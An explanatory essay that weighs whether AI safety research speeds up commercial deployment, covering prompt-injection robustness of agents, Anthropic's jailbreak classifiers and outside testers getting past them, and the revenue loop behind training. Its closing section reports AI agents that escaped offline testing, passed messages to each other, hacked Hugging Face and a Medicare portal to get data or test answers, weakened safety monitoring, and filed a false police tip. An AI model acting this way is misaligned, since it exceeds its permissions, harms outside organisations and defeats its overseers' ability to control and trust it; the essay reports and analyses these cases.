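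Personal agents, which work through a user's own accounts, are a larger test. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* notes that they can do more when people give them more access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. On December 2, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. An agent with those powers could commit theft if it followed a hidden instruction.

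The timing of Dots fits the idea that resistance to prompt injection leads companies to widen access. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra less than a quarter as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had a much more resistant model to build on by the time it offered Dots to more customers. But OpenAI had offered Dots to customers on more expensive plans since September, and companies often start with those customers simply because a new product is costly to run.

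Muse fits less well with the idea that agents must resist prompt injection before people give them access. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded 15.2% of the time against Meta's Muse Wonder model and 38.6% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1. Both rates were higher than those for the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These results are for the models alone, and Meta may protect the agent in other ways. Still, probably few of the 10 million people compared attack success rates before signing up. For consumer agents, a good injection score probably matters mainly because the developer risks bad publicity and lawsuits if its agent empties someone's account.

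### Why banks blocked outside agents

Banks have more to lose than most users, and in October 2026 several large American ones moved to keep outside agents out of customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking these agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. These moves may be evidence that vulnerability to attack holds agents back, but they aren't conclusive.

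But the reasons that Mills gives are mostly about identity and control:

- Customers were giving agents their usernames and passwords, although most banks require people to log in themselves.
- The banks had not vetted the agents.
- Banks struggled to tell an agent from a person, or an agent that the customer had authorised from one that had got in some other way.
- Executives feared what an agent might do if it could buy things or move money, and some banks had seen agents appear to act beyond their users' instructions.

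The article doesn't mention prompt injection. Hidden instructions could cause behaviour that a customer never asked for, but so could an agent's own mistakes. The extent of that behaviour is also uncertain. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the reported detections.

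Even an agent immune to prompt injection would break these banks' rules if it logged in with a customer's password. The bank couldn't tell it apart from a less resistant agent or a thief. Better injection defenses might help an agent pass a bank's vetting, but the bank would first need a way to identify the agent and confirm what the customer had allowed it to do. Building that mostly takes work on login systems and contracts, where AI safety researchers have no special advantage.

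Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, just as they already give budgeting apps read-only access. This lets an agent see a balance but not transfer money, whatever instructions it has read. But the restriction applies only at the bank. If the same agent can also read strangers' emails and send its own, a hidden instruction could still make it pass on the customer's financial details. The bank can't control those other permissions, so it might want evidence that the agent resists such attacks before sharing the data.

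Many customers had already given their login details to an agent that the bank hadn't had a chance to vet, Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Bank executives expect customers to keep wanting agents, and several told Mills that they would have to find a middle ground. Better resistance to prompt injection could make that compromise come sooner or include the power to make payments. It would do less to increase access among customers who had already handed over their login details.

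## Misuse safeguards as a condition for releasing powerful models

Developers mainly keep a model off the market when they fear people will misuse it, for example to hack or to make biological weapons, so the relevant kind of robustness is resistance to jailbreaks. If a developer is withholding a model because its safeguards are too weak, research that strengthens them can allow the developer to bring it to market.

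### How company policies tie release to safeguards

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were well below certain danger thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in place and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the required safeguards ready in time.

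Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' inputs and the model's answers. Without them, Anthropic would probably have had to hold Opus 4 back under its own policy. But it had already published a prototype of the classifiers early that year, and the release wasn't visibly delayed. The case is therefore little evidence of how long Anthropic would have held back a model if the safeguards hadn't been ready.

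Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes this to mean that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit.

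### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On February 24, the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. They found that it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, largely because of this ability. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

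This is the clearest recent case of a company withholding a finished model, but the company's policy didn't require this, and managers could have decided otherwise. In a footnote to its report on the model, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it considered the risk of catastrophe from each of them low. It had not assessed hacking under the policy.

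Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to release models this capable once it had better safeguards. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet.

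A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone because, it wrote, the safeguards "are now robust enough for a general release". Project Glasswing's members got Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

The two statements are hard to reconcile if Anthropic had to invent the safeguards in seven days. More likely, the safeguards were nearly finished and Anthropic settled for a cruder version than it wanted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. On June 2, it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released were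 strong but deliberately imprecise, and blocked many harmless requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones.

On May 26, Anthropic had also revised its danger threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording matched the danger better. Two weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A reader of the policy can't tell whether the model would have reached the old one.

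### How the safeguards work, and how well

As in Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection, a probe does the first check. It monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and, if it finds signs of hacking, alerts a classifier that decides whether to block the request. When the classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user sees a notice. Similar safeguards cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

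Anthropic's early data showed requests passing to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, customers got essentially the full abilities of Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even with this fallback, Fable 5 scored four points higher than any other model on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The safeguards let Anthropic sell nearly all of the model's abilities while withholding the small part that had kept it off the market.

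Anthropic measured robustness by having an automated attacker try to get each model to complete short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns per attempt. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Most of these tasks were simple, and some had innocent uses.

Human testers also found the safeguards difficult to beat. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards like Fable's. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, and only two people found a way to complete a single task. But Britain's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long attacks reliably. Anthropic released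 the model while this testing was still going on. It thought preventing jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's tests. Still, it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government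 lifted the ban on June 30.

For those 18 days, permission to sell the model seems to have depended on a better safeguard. The safeguard may not have been the only condition, because Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models and dedicated staff to help test them.

### What the safeguards cost

The figure of 5% of sessions includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so Anthropic wrongly interrupted at most 5% of sessions. The safeguards were much more disruptive for people with biology questions, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all such questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these interruptions by about 85% in testing. Anthropic therefore later judged that Fable 5 could safely answer most of the biology questions that the safeguards had been sending to a weaker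 model.

Nearly all of this blocking of harmless requests came from the classifiers. Mythos 5 itself refused only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The hacking classifier intentionally blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Fable 5.1, which followed in September, has a wider margin. Anthropic says it still produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but the company doesn't count intentional blocks as false positives, so users may notice less improvement than this suggests.

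Anthropic also began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". A business with confidential files might prefer a weaker model that doesn't require this data retention. So safeguards that make a release possible can also put off some buyers.

The computing cost of safeguards has fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype from Anthropic cut the share of synthetic jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The company's next version, described in early 2026, added only about 1% to computing costs, partly because a probe that needs little computation checked everything, and a more demanding classifier ran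 only when the probe detected something suspicious. Fable 5 uses the same arrangement. A developer that serves hundreds of millions of people might hesitate to add almost a quarter to its computing bill, but a 1% increase is unlikely to affect a release.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which it rates "Critical" for hacking. Normally that would mean it had judged its safeguards adequate. But the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so weaker safeguards would not necessarily have prevented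 either release.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The result supports OpenAI's rating of the danger the safeguards are meant to contain, but it isn't evidence about how well they work.

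The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro. It couldn't rely on classifiers because it planned to let anyone download the model, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave the classifiers out. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement in hacking.

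Moonshot published the model on November 4 anyway. Its safeguard may have made the release somewhat safer, but it is hard to believe that Moonshot would accept a score of 81% and withhold the model at 90.5%. Better filtering would probably have changed the model more than it changed Moonshot's decision to release it.

### Whether Fable 5 would have stayed restricted

The best evidence that safeguards allowed Anthropic to release its model to the public is that it still restricts the version without them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but the public can use only Fable, which has the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company did the same with version 5.1 in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is again available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

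This comparison probably exaggerates how firm Anthropic would have been. Once most customers can buy Fable, the company loses little by withholding Mythos. Without a safeguarded version to sell, it would have had to turn down nearly all the demand for its best model, and managers would have been under much more pressure to find a reason to release it.

In June, at least, competitors added little to that pressure. The AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 better at expert-level hacking tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested, so Anthropic could have waited without falling behind. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 "by weeks or months". That estimate is for replacing a crude classifier with a precise one. Without any classifier, the delay might have been longer, if the company had kept to its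 position.

There are also good reasons to think it would have relaxed the restriction eventually. It had imposed the restriction voluntarily. It had put Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers under a separate framework for hacking risk, and it described the extra safeguards as its own choice. It could also have kept adding vetted customers until the programme was close to a general release. In the June 2 announcement, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves.

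Anthropic had already shown that it would use a different safeguard when a robust one wasn't ready, rather than delay a launch. Fable 5 came with another set of restrictions, on helping people build the most advanced AI models, because the company worried about speeding up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker. It estimated that these restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). At first, users weren't told when the restrictions applied. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, "which takes time to get right", whereas hidden ones had let it "ship quickly". After complaints, it apologised and made the restrictions visible within days.

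By the autumn, rival models would have made it harder for Anthropic to justify waiting. In June, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, and Moonshot's model was free to download. If Anthropic would have released its model without safeguards at that point, having them brought the general release forward by about five months at most. Anthropic might instead have kept waiting, since OpenAI's models also had safeguards and Moonshot's was less capable overall. In that case, the figure could be higher. It could be as low as a few weeks if Anthropic would simply have finished the safeguards later.

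Even a five-month delay would have affected customers more than AI development. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview from February, more than three months before the public could use Fable 5. Withholding the model delayed sales income and the help it could give outside researchers, but Anthropic could still use it to help build its successor.

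## Whether revenue from deployment pays for larger training runs

The last step in the acceleration argument is that money from sales brings more powerful AI sooner. A developer can spend revenue on research, and it can also cite growing sales when asking investors and lenders for much larger sums. Investors paid for nearly all of the early models, and customers have only recently become an important direct source of research money.

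### Where a customer's payment goes

Suppose the firm with the invoices pays Anthropic $100 for an agent's work. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. On average, then, about $15 of the firm's $100 pays for running the agent.

Research computing probably takes another $35 or so of the $100. Kahn gives a higher figure of $9.7 billion, or $60 of the $100, but that may include researchers' pay. The lower estimate comes from his report that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing of all kinds. If that held throughout the half-year, the whole computing bill was at most about $8 billion, which leaves a little under $6 billion for research.

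Most of the $35 pays for experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and finances behind AI, found that the final training runs for released models took a small share of research computing at all three companies it studied. About $2 of the $35 pays for safety work, if one week in July was typical. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate for that week.

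Revenue from customers could not have paid for the early models. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, when its sales were still far below OpenAI's. OpenAI took in only $28 million in 2022, the year before it released GPT-4, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that even in 2025, the revenue Anthropic had left after paying to serve its customers covered less than half of its training costs.

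| Anthropic | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Left over | Research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $13.9 billion | About $6 billion |

Revenue has to cover salaries and other expenses as well as training. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it from an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value.

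OpenAI relied much more on investors, at least in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs that year, citing audited accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The two companies' revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through another company's cloud platform, while OpenAI counted only a fifth of such payments before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

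### How sales bring in outside money

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind the plan, more than five times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. Lenders agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026.

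Anthropic itself borrowed less than half of the money. For the chips, the lenders lent $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the machines, promised to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion of these loans if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%, partly because the protected lenders also get repaid first. Even if the promise accounted for the full 2.75-point difference, doing without it would have added only about $660 million a year to the interest on the $24 billion, provided enough lenders were still willing to lend.

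So developers don't have to sell a dependable product before they can afford bigger computers. But the lenders were counting on future sales, and Epoch AI argues that Anthropic's growth since then has made it easier to raise even larger sums. A fix that makes agents more trustworthy could therefore attract money before it earns any, if lenders expect it to sell.

Anthropic has since committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of it is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments.

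Anthropic could pay the first year's bill without any revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November, shares worth about $81 billion were sold in its initial public offering, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Anthropic may not have received the full amount, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also allowed existing shareholders to sell shares and keep the proceeds. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the offering.

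A company with access to that much money won't cancel next year's experiments because some firms are slow to automate tasks like invoice processing. Extra sales have more effect on how much computing capacity it orders for later years. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has contracts worth $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If sales disappoint, it will presumably order less in the next round.

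### A simple model of the loop

You and Bye describe a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing, which produces better AI. Suppose each extra dollar of revenue eventually leads to g further dollars through this loop. Those g dollars bring in another g², and so on, so the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

if g is below 1. When g is 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain. When g is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, has to stop it.

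If the company spends 35 cents of each extra dollar of revenue on research computing, the average for the first half of 2026, then g depends on how much each research dollar later adds to the revenue the company would otherwise have had.

| Later revenue per research dollar | g | Total from $1 of extra sales |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.175 | $1.21 |
| $1 | 0.35 | $1.54 |
| $2 | 0.70 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 1.05 | No limit within the model |

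Outside funding strengthens the loop. If investors and lenders provide another 35 cents for research for each extra dollar of sales, g in the second row rises from 0.35 to 0.70. The result is therefore very sensitive to two quantities that nobody has measured well.

The loop also takes time. If each round takes a year and g is 0.5, an extra dollar becomes $1.50 after one year and $1.75 after two. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the later rounds come too late to matter. A round may take longer than a year if the developer has to wait for a new data center.

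Growth alone isn't enough to estimate g, because growth compares one year with the next, while g compares the same year with and without an extra dollar. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but that doesn't mean that each dollar led to 12 more. Suppose two developers each grow from $1 billion to $4 billion. The loop is strong at the first, which would have stayed at $1 billion if it hadn't spent its sales income on research. It is absent at the second, which would have reached $4 billion anyway because investors had already paid for its next model and customers were still discovering the current one.

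According to You and Bye, revenue will probably keep rising for a while even if models stop improving, because more people will start using the existing ones. Some of Anthropic's growth also came at OpenAI's expense, and revenue that moves from one leading developer to another adds little to the industry's research budget. To avoid this problem, they combine the two companies' annualized revenue, which rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The combined figure still doesn't separate the effect of earlier investment from the effect of earlier sales.

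A better test would be a change in sales unrelated to how good the models are. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, in a dispute over what the military could do with them. If the company's research depends heavily on revenue, losing those sales should eventually have reduced it. But the loss was too small to detect beside the growth in sales to businesses, and the company kept raising money.

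### What Anthropic tells investors about errors and trust

Anthropic's managers evidently regard errors as a commercial problem. In its prospectus, which has to tell investors what could hurt the business, the company admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", either because they are misaligned or because someone specified their objective badly.

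Customers could respond quickly to such an incident. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's computing contracts are much less flexible, because it owes much of the money however little its customers use. Kahn reports that the company is trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

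Errors could also slow Anthropic's own research. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure alignment may decline because its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Fixing that problem would protect its research schedule as well as its sales.

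Some of Anthropic's safety policies may drive customers away. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it warns that the resulting dispute could lead buyers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Its prospectus discusses the requirement to keep customers' data when they use Fable, which Mowshowitz lists among the possible reasons growth slowed in the third quarter.

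These disclosures are weak evidence about the size of any effect. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they have little reason to leave out unlikely ones. A warning that customers might leave after a serious failure also doesn't show how many more customers a company would gain if failures became rarer.

### How much of the revenue comes from reliability

You and Bye suggest that revenue surged in 2026 because coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Reliability was probably part of that threshold, but developers would have made much of the improvement in reliability anyway for commercial reasons. The surge is therefore better evidence that customers will pay for dependable agents than that safety research increased revenue.

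The effect of price was smaller and easier to measure. Between the second and third quarters, contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion, so higher usage must have added roughly $6 billion. Some of that usage may have come from customers attracted by the lower prices.

The third quarter is also a rough test of whether resistance to attack increases sales. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which was much harder to hijack with hidden instructions than its predecessor. Yet the company's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and to a strong rival model from OpenAI. Firms may take months to give a safer agent more access, so any increase in sales could come later. But over this one quarter, customers'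 opinion of the models' general usefulness seems to have mattered more than resistance to attack.

When a developer charges by use, making its agent more reliable can reduce its revenue. Suppose a customer pays the developer $5 each time the agent attempts a job, and retries until the job succeeds. At an 80% success rate, each finished job costs the customer $6.25 on average. At 95%, the cost falls to about $5.26, so the developer earns 16% less per job. The customer has to give the agent about 19% more work to make up the difference. This could easily happen if the better agent can take on new tasks, but the developer will earn less from a customer who only wants the old ones done.

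No published figures separate these causes, so any estimate must start with a guess. Suppose improvements in reliability, including honesty and robustness, account for a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and safety researchers made a quarter of those improvements before anyone else would have. Their work would then account for 5% of revenue.

To turn this into time, one needs to know how much research speeds up when a company can afford more computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

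software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If research computing rises by 5% and labour stays the same, progress is about 1.022 times as fast (1.05^0.45). If powerful AI was otherwise five years away, it arrives five to six weeks sooner. A loop with g = 0.5 would double the extra revenue to 10% and bring powerful AI forward by about 11 weeks, which is within Habryka's 2023 range for ChatGPT. If safety researchers account for 1% of revenue instead of 5%, powerful AI arrives just over a week sooner without the loop.

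These estimates assume that the extra revenue goes into research immediately, that the loop also finishes immediately, and that Anthropic sets the pace for the whole field. All three assumptions make the acceleration look larger. On the other hand, AI now does some of the research, so more computing can also add research labour. If computing and labour both rose by 5%, progress would be 5% faster, and powerful AI would arrive about 12 weeks sooner even without the loop.

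Money may explain more of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research than METR's estimate implies. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more computing to test the extra ideas its AI-assisted researchers produced, and that counting this computing separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

### Limits on turning money into computing

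Extra revenue speeds up research only if there is computing power available to buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centers and equipment this year, which still wasn't enough to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

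During a computing shortage, part of any extra revenue only raises the price of computing. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals are a sign of this. They may also explain why its computing bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, much faster than its revenue. Some of that increase bought more computing, but some paid owners more for the same machines.

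Serving customers can take computing away from research. If Anthropic has a fixed number of chips this month, a chip that is processing a customer's invoices can't run an experiment. A sudden rise in sales could slow research until new capacity arrives, although the company could instead limit customers' use, as developers sometimes do.

A rich developer can also outbid less profitable users for chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. A developer that began with a tenth of the world's stock could sustain those growth rates for eight years before owning all of it. For now, more revenue can speed up the leading developers even if it doesn't speed up chip production. The field as a whole gains less when these developers take chips from each other.

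Chip production is growing quickly, but more slowly than the AI developers' purchases. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Data centers also need large power connections, permits and construction crews. Anthropic spread part of its buildout over five sites with different data center developers, so it can build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to secure all the land and electricity.

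Outside money could run short too. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five of the biggest technology companies were on track to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They will need to borrow or use savings to keep this up, which makes the buildout more sensitive to investor sentiment. Sentiment worsened in October and November, when an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. But Anthropic held its record share sale during this decline, so investors had not stopped funding leading developers.

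Even after the slowdown, Anthropic's sales growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year if it continued. That is faster than the fourfold annual growth that You estimates for the company's computing spending. The danger for Anthropic is a much sharper slowdown, because its bills are fixed and its customers can leave. The loop would then work in reverse, with lost sales leading to further lost sales. With g at 0.5, a scandal that initially cost $1 billion in sales would eventually cost $2 billion in total.

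Even if Anthropic stopped paying for the chips it leases, the computing available for AI might not fall. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale, and another developer could use the chips.

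## Whether AI failures have led to caution

Incidents in 2026 tested the argument that visible failures make people careful. Between July and October, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into or interfered with other organisations' systems during training and testing. Whether this led to caution depends on what counts as caution. A developer can patch the fault and carry on, or it can restrict a product. A government can change the law. People who value warnings because they fear much stronger systems mostly want development to slow down, which is harder to achieve.

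### Three incidents and how long they stayed hidden

The most serious incident began during safety testing. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack to decide what safeguards they needed, and it had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. It meant the agents to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and looked for answers to the test tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

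A month earlier, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

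The third case did the least damage. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms. The tip went to spam, and nobody investigated it.

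| | Agent acted | Developer traced it | Developer told the victim | Public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 20 | By July 21 | July 21 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |
| Police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Australian agency and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened only when the developers told them, about 12 weeks after the event.

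The two long delays had different causes. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip and nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". OpenAI found the Medicare breach within eight weeks but took another four to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings. When OpenAI did report the breach, it wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff took a day and a half to notice the message. The prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days.

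By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, it also reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Anthropic reported in October that, besides the police tip, its models had exploited flaws in outside servers, worked around restrictions to get data that a site charged for, and submitted forms to a government website when they should have stopped first. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of this to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of giving up.

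### What the developers did

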